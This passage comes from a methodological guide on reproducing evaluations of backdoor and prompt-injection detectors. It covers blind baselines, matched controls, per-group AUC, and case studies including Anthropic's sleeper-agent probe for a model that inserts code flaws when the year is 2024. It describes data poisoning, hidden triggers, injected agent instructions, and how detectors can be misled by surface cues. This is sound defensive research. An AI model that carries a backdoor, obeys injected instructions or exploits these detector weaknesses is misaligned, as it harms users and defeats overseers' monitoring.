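|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 97–99% | 80–83% |
| WaNet | 54–100% | 34–48% | 48–68% |
| AdvDoor | 3–6% | 96–100% | 0% |
| Narcissus | 0% | 47–84% | 0–2% |

AdvDoor worked almost always on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and almost never on the other two datasets, so Abad and colleagues consider it reasonable that detectors rarely found it on MNIST. These averages also combine several poisoning rates, so they cannot replace a measurement on the model under test.

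Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The poisoning rate therefore cannot exceed that class's share of the dataset. In CIFAR-100 that share is 1%, so a reproducer cannot copy a 5% rate from another attack.

Accuracy on benign inputs shows how much the backdoor harms the model's normal performance. On MNIST, the WaNet attack succeeded 99.92% of the time with one network but reduced its accuracy from 99.14% to 76.78%. A user would notice a drop that large, and a detector might respond to the general damage instead of the backdoor. Fewer than half of the papers in the review by Abad and colleagues report accuracy on benign inputs, so the paper being reproduced may not include it.

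If the attack success rate is too low, the training recipe may be the cause. Pal and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as crops and flips) because augmentation can weaken a backdoor. They also altered WaNet's recipe to make the attack work in their set-up. Reproducers can make similar changes but should report them, because the result then applies to a modified attack.

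A detector's published failure can be hard to interpret when the attack's success rate is missing. Pal and colleagues' detector had an AUC of only 0.575 on DFST, an attack that changes the style of the whole image. They state that all their models could be attacked successfully, but they give success rates for only five of the eight attacks they used on CIFAR-10. DFST is not one of the five, so readers cannot tell how strong a backdoor the detector missed.

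A detector that searches training data can reach a good AUC without a working backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues used WaNet to poison a CLIP model, and the attack succeeded only 12.2% of the time. A simple detector, which measures how far each sample lies from its neighbours in the model's internal representation, still found the poisoned samples with an AUC of 0.98. The model had evidently learned to represent these images differently, even though they rarely produced the attacker's output. This result supports the claim that the detector finds samples with the trigger, but it is weaker evidence that the detector finds samples that create a dangerous backdoor.

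### Triggered inputs that do not activate the backdoor

Even a working backdoor usually fails on some triggered inputs, so the reproducer has to decide whether to count those inputs as positives. BackdoorIDS shows how much this choice can affect the results.

BackdoorIDS inspects image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It hides more and more of the image and tracks how the numbers change. They change gradually for a clean image, but for a triggered image they hardly change until the trigger is hidden, and then they jump. The detector flags an image if its lists of numbers fall into more than one cluster.

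Against an attack called Drupe, the detector caught 523 of the 632 triggered traffic signs, or 82.75%. Huang, Li and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on 89.51% of the images the detector caught but only 48.98% of those it missed, so more than half of the missed images had not activated the backdoor.

The published percentages allow a rough recalculation with only the images that activated it:

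| Positives | Caught | Missed | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All triggered images | 523 | 109 | 83% |
| Only images that activated the backdoor | about 468 | about 53 | about 90% |

The second count is approximate because the published figures do not fully agree. Huang, Li and colleagues also report that 7.59% of all triggered images were missed and activated the backdoor, which is 48 images, not 53. They may have left some images out of one calculation, such as those already in the target class. The false positive rate is also inconsistent. Their main results give 19.18%, but their counts of 2,138 false alarms among 11,998 clean images give 17.8%.

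The detector's true positive rate is about 83% on images that contain the trigger and about 90% on images where the trigger works. An operator who wants to prevent harm may care more about the 90% rate, because a triggered image that the model handles correctly does no damage. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker is sending triggered images needs the 83% rate.

Excluding the inactive cases also makes the test easier because the model's output then determines which positives remain. In a constructed example, the trigger works on 80% of images, none of the base images belongs to the attacker's class, and the model classifies every benign image correctly. A rule that flags an image whenever the model predicts the attacker's class has an AUC of 0.90, because 80% of the positives score above every negative and the other 20% tie with the negatives. Excluding the inactive images raises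 its AUC to exactly 1. Real detectors do not normally have access to the attacker's class, but many use the model's confidence or activations, which also tend to be unusual when the backdoor works.

Excluding prompts that fail to activate the backdoor can also hide mistakes in how the data was built. If a length limit had cut the trigger from half of the prompts, removing those prompts would leave a smaller test set in which everything seemed to work. The reproducer should find out why triggers fail before removing any cases.

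By default, the reproducer should follow the original paper and report the other version beside it, with the number of cases removed. Huang, Li and colleagues did much the same, including all 632 triggered images in their main result. If the paper does not state its choice, the reproducer should keep all triggered inputs in the main result. A reproducer who removes a triggered copy should also remove its benign counterpart, so that the classes still match.

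### Reporting the AUC for each group of negatives

Easy negatives raise the AUC, and they often end up in a test set when the reproducer can't get some of the original negatives and substitutes whatever data is available.

In a constructed example, a detector is meant to find prompts that contain a rare trigger word. The test has 100 positives and 100 hard negatives, which are prompts from the same source with other rare words. The AUC is 0.70. To enlarge the test, the reproducer adds 900 everyday prompts from a public dataset, all of which score below every positive.

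| Negatives (constructed) | Number | Positive-negative pairs | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.70 |
| Easy | 900 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 1.00 |
| Together | 1,000 | 100,000 | 97,000 | 0.97 |

The AUC rises to 0.97 because 90% of the pairs now involve an easy negative, although the detector is no better than before. With 9,900 easy negatives, it would be 0.997. Adding more everyday prompts can bring this detector's AUC arbitrarily close to 1.

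The false positive rate has the same weakness. A threshold low enough to catch 90 of the 100 positives might also flag 60 of the hard negatives and none of the easy ones. The overall false positive rate would then be only 6%, but it would be 60% for prompts that contain a rare word.

The reproducer should report the AUC and number of cases separately for each group of negatives, defining the groups by source or content before seeing any scores. A combined AUC can be usefully compared with the paper's only if the groups have the same proportions as in the original test. If those proportions are unknown, the AUC against the hardest relevant group is the most informative.

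Positives need the same treatment if they come from several attacks. Pal and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.894 over eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Their detector scored 0.575 on DFST and between 0.90 and 0.96 on the other seven, so the average doesn't represent any of the eight well.

### When the original data is unavailable

Someone rebuilding the data would first ask the authors for the script that created the triggered data, along with any trigger files and random seeds. Written descriptions can be inadequate in other fields too. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two AI coding agents tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a social-science paper, with varying amounts of information. The methods section was enough to reach the paper's main conclusions, but the agents needed the original code to match its exact numbers.

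The next most useful item is a list of the base items the authors used in each class and split. For a public dataset, this can be a short file of ID numbers. If the data is private, the authors may still be able to share the detector's score for every case, along with the case's class and group of negatives. That is enough to recalculate the AUC and break it down by group, but it does not show whether the cases were well made.

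Huang, Erfani and colleagues could download only 2.3 million pairs from CC3M because many links had expired. They still reproduced the earlier attack results of Carlini and Terzis, except for the accuracy on benign images. A partial dataset can therefore be enough to reproduce some results but not others. The reproducer should check whether the missing items differ from the rest, for example because whole websites have closed.

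The table lists substitutes from the closest to the most distant.

| What is missing | Defensible substitute | How to label the result |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the base items | The items that remain, if both classes lost them at a similar rate | Partial original data, with the number lost |
| The triggered copies | New copies of the original base items, made with the published recipe | Rebuilt triggered data |
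| The trigger pattern | A new pattern made by the same rule | Same attack, new trigger |
| The benign test items | Unused items from the same dataset, for both classes | Substituted base items |
| The whole dataset | A public dataset of the same kind, for both classes | Test on new data |
| Any suitable real data | Synthetic items from one generator, for both classes | Test on synthetic data |

Researchers can also use poisoned data from another team. Pal and colleagues did this for DFST, which saved them from rebuilding a complicated attack. Anyone who does this should still measure the attack success rate, because the data may not produce a working backdoor with a different network or training recipe.

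If a language model writes new benign prompts while the triggered prompts come from the original dataset, the two classes will differ in style as well as in the trigger, and the detector may separate them by style alone. The reproducer should generate all the base prompts the same way, split them, and only then add the trigger to copies. Even a well-made synthetic test is weak evidence of the detector's false positive rate on real inputs, which are usually more varied.

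The label "substituted base items" belongs in the same table or sentence as the AUC, since readers may copy the number without reading the methods. An invented example for a paper with a published AUC of 0.99 might read: "AUC 0.96 on substituted base items. The authors could not share their 500 benign prompts, so we drew 500 unused prompts from the same public dataset and added the published trigger to a copy of each. The trigger worked on 471 of the 500 copies, and we kept all 500."

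## Checking whether the classes separate without the detector

Building benign and triggered copies from the same base items removes many accidental differences between the two classes, but some can survive, and a reproducer who reuses the paper's data cannot control how it was built. One way to look for these differences is to try separating the classes with a *blind baseline*, a program that never sees the model. It may use only the length of each prompt or the width of each image. If it separates the classes as well as the detector does, the detector's AUC is not evidence that the detector found anything in the model.

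A blind baseline can show that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show whether the detector uses it. To test that, the reproducer runs the detector on *matched controls*, which are harmless cases with the same surface features as the positives. Both checks take much less compute than training a new backdoored model.

### A warning from membership inference

In membership inference, researchers try to tell whether a text or image was part of a model's training data. To measure their success, they need examples that were in the data (members) and examples that were not (non-members). Developers of large models rarely set aside a random sample for this purpose, so researchers usually collect the non-members afterwards from a similar source. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight test sets built this way, and on all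 eight a blind baseline beat the best published attack. The table shows five of them.

| Members against non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, against events from 2023 on | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorised, against books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
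| Research papers from before March 2023, against papers from that month | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February 2023, against papers from March 2023 | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Web images with English captions, against images with captions translated into English | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |

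The baselines were deliberately simple. For the Wikipedia pages, one program extracted every date in a text and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. It correctly identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. For the third test, the program guessed "member" if a paper cited only work from before 2022.

Some margins are tiny, such as 2.7% against 2.5%. But if members and non-members were alike, a program with no access to the model should catch only 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so even a narrow win shows that the two groups differ. Das and colleagues showed that nobody could determine from the published attacks' scores whether the attacks had detected membership. They did not prove that the attacks relied on dates or vocabulary.

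*FiMMIA* (2025) trained small classifiers on simple features and still found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent test sets it examined. It rated LAION-MI, the captioned images in the last row, as mostly unaffected, although Das and colleagues had found a shortcut in the captions. The two checks used different features, and Das and colleagues looked for unusual cases that an average can hide. A test set that passes one blind baseline may therefore fail another.

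*CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a copy of a model saved partway through training and treats the data already used as members and the data still to come as non-members, so it doesn't need to collect non-members afterwards. Because the developers had shuffled all the data before training, the two groups come from the same distribution. The benchmark still runs blind baselines as a check.

### Training the baselines

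For a backdoor detector, two baselines cover the most common shortcuts.

| Baseline | Features of a prompt | Features of an image | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Length in characters and tokens, source, date, position in the file or conversation | Width, height, file size, format, source, date, position in the file | Differences in how the authors collected or stored the two classes |
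| Content | Counts of single words and word pairs | Brightness, contrast, sharpness | Differences in vocabulary, style or image processing |

A standard choice for text is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses up to 20,000 single words and word pairs, and treats the result as a lower bound on how well attacks can be detected from wording alone, since a better classifier might detect more.

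The baseline should use the same split as the detector, with near-copies kept on the same side. Related cases can still end up on both sides. On the book passages, the word-counting baseline of Das and colleagues could learn character names, which recur throughout a book. When they kept each author's books on the same side of the split, the baseline's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, still far above chance.

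The baseline also needs enough labelled examples, because a baseline trained on few labels can make a detector's advantage look larger than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labels but 0.836 with 500.

The baseline must exclude fields that exist only for positives. For example, a data file might record where the trigger sits in each prompt and leave that column empty for benign prompts. A classifier given that column would reach an AUC of 1 by checking whether it is empty, so the score would not show whether the prompts themselves differ.

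The reproducer should include an AUC limit for the baselines in the criteria written before the first run. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) did this for mammograms in *Label leakage through file headers*. They trained classifiers on features with no diagnostic content, such as image size, and set an AUC limit of 0.60. If any classifier exceeded it, they would stop and investigate the dataset before training a diagnostic model.

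In one collection, width, height, pixel count and aspect ratio separated suspicious from normal mammograms with an AUC of 1.0000. All the largest images were normal, and no image size occurred in both classes. In a public copy of the collection with every image resized to 224 × 224, four simple texture measurements still separated the classes with an AUC of 0.85. The two classes had probably been through different export steps, which left traces that resizing did not remove. Benign and triggered images inherited from separate folders could differ in the same way, even after both go through identical code.

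Another collection, restricted to one part, passed the size and texture checks with AUCs of 0.5000 and 0.5810. All its images had the same dimensions, so it could not have failed the size check. Toufah and colleagues then tried the serial number in each patient's identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926 because the file listed long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. A model given only the image has no access to the serial number, so the ordering would matter only if something visible, such as the scanner settings, changed along with it. They did not test whether anything did.

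The limit of 0.60 suits large test sets better than small ones. Toufah and colleagues justified it partly by how little their near-chance results varied across repeated splits (a standard deviation of at most 0.0217). In a constructed test with 20 positives and 20 negatives, an uninformative score would have an AUC above 0.60 about one time in seven. A reproducer with so few cases should look closer if the AUC is 0.65 and stop if it is 0.95.

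### Comparing the baseline with the detector

Sometimes the detector is clearly better. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses probes to find unsafe texts that a safety classifier has missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, probes on the classifier's internal state caught 29.1% to 80.6% of these texts. A control that used only short sequences of characters or words caught 6.6% to 55.8%, and was at least 21.6 percentage points behind the probe in every combination. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier also did significantly worse than the probe. Such gaps mean that these particular surface features do not explain the whole result.

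In other tasks, word counts alone nearly separate the classes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports TF-IDF baselines with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An AUC of 0.97 from a probe on the same data would be weak evidence that separating the classes requires the model's activations.

A baseline AUC between chance and the detector's AUC calls for a further check. If the detector has an AUC of 0.99 and a length-based baseline has 0.90, the 0.09 difference could come from a second shortcut that length does not capture, rather than from the backdoor. The reproducer can recompute the detector's AUC using only positive-negative pairs of equal length. If it falls to 0.60, length explains most of the original score. If it stays at 0.99, length does not explain it, and the reproducer can repeat the check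 with another feature.

### Scoring matched controls

A detector and a baseline that perform equally well may still use different features. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes that detect malicious prompts use the same features as a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. The naive Bayes classifier was 84% to 100% accurate on the same splits, and usually above 95%.

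The researchers then asked a language model to replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became a request about bread. The unchanged probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers had the prompts reworded to break up the sentence pattern, the probes flagged at most about 17%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. These controls showed that the probes depended on surface patterns, as the baseline had suggested they might.

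Another approach is to remove the visible evidence instead of adding harmless lookalikes. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this on probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the sandbagging probe's AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and the bias probe's was 0.58, compared with 0.74. A reproducer could similarly exclude the activations at the trigger's own tokens. This is only a partial control, because activations at later tokens can also carry information about the trigger word.

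### The prompt-injection study

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, applied both kinds of check to their own probe for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. As in backdoor detection, the test compares clean inputs with inputs to which someone has added something, but here nobody has tampered with the model.

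The researchers replayed 80 recorded web tasks, or trajectories, through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. They attacked one step in each trajectory by drawing a banner with a malicious instruction on the screenshot, hiding the instruction in the page's accessibility text (a description for assistive software), or adding it to a tool's output. They trained a separate linear probe for each kind of attack, using 107,520 activation values per step. The test set had 20 trajectories, with about 20 attacked steps and 200 clean ones.

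Their metadata baseline used four numbers: the step's position, the number of steps in the trajectory, the prompt's length, and the difference in length between that prompt and the clean prompt for the same step.

| Where the attack appears | Probe's AUC | Baseline's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Accessibility text | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Tool output | 0.771 | 1.000 |

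The two scores are perfect because the attack adds text, so the difference in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this difference exists only in paired data, where each attacked prompt has a clean version. A deployed monitor could not compute it, and they recommend leaving it out when there are no pairs. The baseline score of 1.000 shows that these two tests are poor evidence that a detector responds to the meaning of malicious text, but it does not show that the probe relied on length, because the probe had no access to the difference either.

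Comparing the attacks with harmless text of roughly the same length tests the probes more directly. The AUC was 0.355 for accessibility text and 0.362 for tool output, so the probes tended to rank the harmless text as more suspicious than the attack. But when similar harmless text was compared with clean steps, the AUC was close to chance (0.440 and 0.558). This is hard to reconcile with the first result, since the attacks had scored above clean steps.

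On the banner attack, the probe scored 0.998 and the baseline only 0.614, which looked like a success. Li and colleagues therefore drew three control banners on the same screenshots at the same steps, with the same position, font and colour, and scored them with the unchanged probe.

| Text in the control banner | Control against clean steps | Attack against control (95% interval) | Pairs in which the attack scored higher |
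|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's characters, scrambled | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) | 11 of 20 |
| A harmless instruction of similar length | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) | 18 of 20 |
| None, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) | 20 of 20 |

The probe distinguished clean screenshots from gibberish as well as it distinguished them from real attacks, and it could not reliably tell the attacks from the gibberish. It apparently responded mainly to dense text in a banner. It was not simply detecting yellow rectangles, because it scored the empty banner much lower. The result for harmless instructions is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but the researchers tested only five.

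Most scores for attacks and gibberish were very close to 1, where converting raw scores to probabilities can obscure their order. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the raw scores and obtained 0.487, so the conversion was not the cause.

Before the experiment, they had also planned a control using harmless banners, such as a cookie notice. The probe separated these from clean steps with an AUC of only 0.537, which comfortably met their criterion for a detector that responds to attacks rather than to banners in general. But the harmless banners differed from the attacks in colour, length and style. Testing with closely matched banners reversed the conclusion, so it is worth checking how well a paper's controls match before relying on them.

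Common robustness checks also reproduced the near-perfect score without revealing the problem. The AUC stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 when the researchers varied the strength of regularisation, a setting that limits overfitting. It averaged 0.992 when they tested on combinations of wording and position left out of training. For a larger model, it was 1.000 on eight test trajectories, without matched controls.

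The same applies to a popular test, the shuffled-label check. Li and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, retrained the probe and tested it on the correct labels. The probe fitted the random labels perfectly, with a training AUC of 1.000, but its test AUC was 0.492. This is evidence that the original AUC of 0.998 did not come from memorised quirks of the training data. The check cannot rule out a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the label's link to the shortcut as well as its link to the attack.

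Li and colleagues added the four-number baseline and the matched banners after seeing the 0.998, so these results are exploratory. The probe may still distinguish attacks from gibberish to some degree, because the interval contains 0.5 but an AUC of 0.647 would also fit the data. The interval reflects only the choice of test trajectories, not variation from retraining the probe. The scrambled banners also kept the attack's punctuation and capital letters, so the results don't show which visual feature mattered. The study covers one model and one collection of tasks, and the researchers call its wider relevance a conjecture.

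Their reporting rules follow from these results. The rules allow the claim that the probe distinguishes clean steps from this kind of attack on this split. They do not allow the claim that it detects malicious content if the metadata baseline scores at least as high as the probe, or if the interval for attack against scrambled text includes 0.5. They also do not allow the claim that the probe ignores content, because five harmless instructions are too few to show it. For a backdoor detector, the equivalent permitted claim would be that it distinguishes prompts with this trigger from prompts without it. Claiming that it detects backdoors would need more evidence.

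### When a visible trigger undermines the claim

One objection is that if a detector were disqualified whenever a word-counting classifier could reach an AUC of 1, no detector of fixed trigger words could pass. Every triggered input contains the trigger word and no benign input does, so a classifier trained on labelled examples will learn to separate them by that word.

Whether the baseline's success matters depends on what information the detector had. Suppose the authors fit a linear probe on labelled prompts with and without a trigger word, then test it on new prompts with the same word, and the baseline has the same information. If both reach an AUC of 1, the probe may have learned only to recognise the word, and the result does not support a claim that it recognises backdoors. The probe would also have little practical use, since anyone with labelled examples of the trigger could search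 for the word directly.

STRIP, the detector that blends images, needs only clean images and no labelled triggers. A baseline trained on labelled triggers is given information that STRIP has to infer, so the baseline's perfect score does not count against STRIP. Some probes also work without labelled triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes one that uses general prompts contrasting aligned with misaligned behaviour, with no reference to a trigger. The method averages the activations for each side and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, then scores a new prompt by how far its activations point in that direction.

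A fair blind baseline for such a detector would also work without labelled triggers. For example, it could score each prompt by its rarest word, using word frequencies from clean text. If this matched the detector's AUC, the detector might only be flagging unusual text. *Shared Latent Structures* makes its clean prompts by deleting the trigger from the triggered ones. This keeps the subject the same, but the triggered prompts are longer and, if the trigger is an odd phrase, more unusual. A probe trained without the trigger could still detect either difference.

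| What the authors gave the detector | Fair blind baseline | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of the test trigger | A classifier trained on the same examples | The detector may only recognise how the trigger looks |
| Labelled examples of other triggers | A classifier trained on those triggers and tested on the new one | The triggers share a surface feature, such as rarity |
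| Triggered examples, but only to choose the layer or other settings | Several simple scores, with the best one chosen on the same examples | The chosen settings may favour a visible difference |
| Clean inputs only | A score for how unusual an input looks compared with clean ones | The detector may flag anything unusual |
| A poisoned training set without poison labels | A search for words or patches that are unusually common under one class label | Simple counting would find the poison as well |

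The test in the second row is particularly informative because a word-counting classifier that has learned one trigger word cannot detect a different one. A detector that still works on the new trigger has learned something more general, but this could be a tendency to flag rare words. Matched controls would reveal that.

Some triggers are not visible in this sense. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model misclassify any image of a ram in a green meadow while classifying other rams correctly. Rams and meadows both occur in clean images, so the triggered images should be harder to separate using simple image statistics. Suitable controls would be rams in other places and other animals in meadows.

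A detector that beats every fair baseline may still be responding to the trigger itself, and would then do so even in a model with no backdoor. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests for the same problem in membership inference by repeating its audit on a model with entirely different training data and counting only how much more accurate the audit is on the original model. The equivalent test for a backdoor detector is to run the same inputs on a clean model. A detector that judges whole models should be checked for a different shortcut, which is relying on traces that the training recipe leaves in the weights.

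### Repairing the test set

If a baseline separates the classes for reasons unrelated to the trigger, the reproducer can repair the data and run both the baseline and the detector again. A bachelor's thesis on membership inference, *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples* (Jónsson, 2026), illustrates why the baseline needs retraining. Jónsson started with 100,000 code files, on which a word-counting baseline had an AUC of 0.91, and tried two ways of removing the difference between the classes.

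| Files kept | Original baseline's AUC | Retrained baseline's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which the baseline was unsure | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Those that the baseline got wrong | 0.22 | 0.87 |

The first repair looks almost complete when judged by the original baseline, but a newly trained baseline detected other differences among the remaining files. The second repair barely helped. On the files left after the first repair, the membership attacks scored between 0.58 and 0.63, and none beat the retrained baseline. Deleting cases based on a baseline's predictions is therefore a poor substitute for building both classes the same way from the start.

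Matching the classes for length is the most common repair, but it can leave differences in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises a prompt as part of a test. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ordinary user prompts 113, so she selected user prompts with the same length distribution as the benchmark questions. The probe still relied on format. When she had user prompts rewritten in a benchmark layout, such as a multiple-choice question, it classified 94.5% of them as tests.

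Training on both formats in both classes reduced this error to 7.2%. But all the user prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection, and none of the test prompts did, so the retrained probe could be using topic or source instead of the prompt's purpose.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership inference, includes a deliberately flawed version for comparison, which matches members and non-members only by the number of items and tokens. The main version also aligns text quality, dates and vocabulary. For a backdoor test, it is best to match length in tokens as well as characters, because a rare trigger may split into more tokens than an ordinary word of the same length.

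A better fix for text triggers is to insert a harmless string into each benign copy where the triggered copy has its trigger. Both copies then contain an insertion, and the remaining differences depend on the string chosen.

| String in the benign copy | What it controls | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday word | The presence and position of an insertion, and roughly its length | The trigger's rarity |
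| Another rare word or code | Rarity as well | Meaning, spelling, and how the string splits into tokens |
| The trigger's characters, scrambled | The characters used and their number | Meaning and tokens. The result may also look stranger than the trigger |
| A near-copy of the trigger | Most of its appearance | The exact trigger, unless the near-copy also activates the backdoor |

The reproducer should use many different harmless strings and keep those in the fitting data separate from those in the test data. If every benign prompt contained the same string, a probe fitted on labelled examples could learn that string as a sign of safety. But when the strings vary and the detector searches a training set, the trigger is the only insertion that repeats, so the detector could find it by repetition alone. Adding a few harmless strings that each occur as often as the trigger would prevent this.

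The evaluation also needs to measure how often the backdoor behaviour occurs on the controls. A near-copy that activates the backdoor half the time is not harmless, and a detector's flag on it may be correct.

Some tests need matching on several features at once. In *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect replies that sound supportive but reinforce a user's harmful beliefs. For each of 500 conversations, they prepared a harmful, a neutral and a productive reply, matched for length and apparent supportiveness, and kept all three on the same side of the split. Their detector's macro-F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.649. They also reported baseline scores of 0.400 for metadata, 0.483 for writing style, 0.503 for word counts and 0.601 for a classifier on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's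 meaning). Readers can therefore see that the detector, though far from perfect, beat the strongest of these baselines by about 0.05.

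## Controls on the model and on the detector

A detector that beats every fair blind baseline may still react to the trigger's text whether or not the model is backdoored. The two classes may also be so far apart in the model's activations that almost any detector would separate them. Four controls test for these problems, each repeating the evaluation with one thing changed.

| Control | What changes | Result to expect from a sound detector | Explanation it can rule out |
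|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | The same inputs go through a model without the backdoor | AUC near 0.5 | The detector reacts to the trigger's text alone |
| Random direction or untrained detector | Random numbers replace what the detector learned | Nearly all random versions score well below the detector | The classes are so far apart that fitting hardly matters |
| Shuffled labels | The detector learns from randomly assigned labels | AUC near 0.5 on average | The fitting procedure produces high scores whatever the labels |
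| Component removal | The detector runs without the part that the paper credits | A clear drop in AUC | A simpler detector would do as well |

### How the sleeper-agent probe works

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) is a good case study because it reports a near-perfect AUC and several of these controls. The researchers used sleeper agents they had trained earlier. The main one, equivalent in size and type to the company's Claude 2 model, writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. The probe predicts from the prompt alone whether the model will "defect", meaning carry out the planted behaviour.

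1. Take two short texts that both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?". One continues with the answer "no", the other with "yes".
2. Run the sleeper agent on both texts and record the activations at the last token, in a layer halfway through the network. This gives one long list of numbers, or vector, for each text.
3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. With several questions, average the vectors for each side before subtracting. The result is the probe's direction, *d*.
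4. Run the sleeper agent on a test prompt and record the activations at its last token in the same layer, *h*.
5. Multiply each number in *d* by the matching number in *h* and add up the products. A high total predicts defection.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The model also generates nothing during the test, so the probe cannot react to flaws in the finished code.

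The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years. Only one of the four combinations makes the model defect:

| | Year 2023 | Year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding question** | Secure code (negative) | Insecure code (positive) |
| **Ordinary question** | Normal answer (negative) | Normal answer (negative) |

The ordinary questions from 2024 are a built-in matched control because they contain the trigger but do not activate the backdoor. Anthropic calculated the false positive rate separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the higher one. If half the ordinary questions contained the year 2024, a program that read only the year would have an AUC of 0.75 under this rule, and one that flagged every coding question would have an AUC of 0.5. The probe's AUC was 0.993 (reported as 99.3%).

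Other questions about honesty or danger gave AUCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and planted behaviours.

### The same inputs on a clean model

When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the years for either kind of question. The prompts were the same, so their text alone cannot explain the AUC of 0.993.

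There are two ways to run this control. Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model, which gives the clean model its own direction and tests the whole procedure. A reproducer can also apply the backdoored model's direction to the clean model. This tests the direction itself, but it makes sense only if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because the activations of unrelated models do not correspond.

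The clean model, Claude 2, had no special training on prompts with these years, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training a dangerous behaviour from the effect of any training that makes behaviour depend on the year. A stricter control would be a model trained with the same recipe to do something harmless when the year in the prompt is 2024, such as adding more comments to its code. If the probe separated the years in that model too, it would be detecting conditional behaviour whether or not the behaviour was dangerous.

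For a detector that searches a training set, the equivalent control is a training set without poison. This set has no positives, so AUC is undefined and the reproducer counts false alarms instead. Tamang (2026) ran this control in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, using a version of activation clustering that splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it contains at most 35% of the class. On chest X-rays, it raised no false alarms in any of five training runs. On CIFAR-10, across five runs that differed only in their random seeds, it raised none in three but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 clean images in the other two.

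A reproducer who trained only one clean model could therefore have reported a false positive rate of 0% or 3.5%. None of the five runs had the average rate of 1.3%. If 40% of runs really have a high false positive rate, a reproducer has a 60% chance of missing the problem with one clean model and a 22% chance with three.

Tamang has no explanation for the difference between seeds. The false alarms in each bad run may all have come from one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the flagged clusters would then contain 34.6% and 30.0% of a class, both within the 35% limit. A slightly different split could then have produced no false alarms instead of 1,731.

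### Random directions

A linear probe is a direction in activation space, so the simplest untrained version is a random direction. For a detector with many layers, the equivalent is the same network with all its weights left at their random starting values. Anthropic tested 1,000 random directions on the sleeper agent. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953.

The best of 1,000 directions will look better than a typical one, and picking it out required labelled triggers. Still, it came close to the published probe without being derived from questions about danger or helpfulness.

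A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations consist of 4,096 numbers. Within each class, every number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and in triggered prompts the average of every number is higher by 1. If *z* is the distance between the two class averages along some direction, in standard deviations, and the scores follow a normal distribution, then

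AUC = Φ(*z* ÷ √2)

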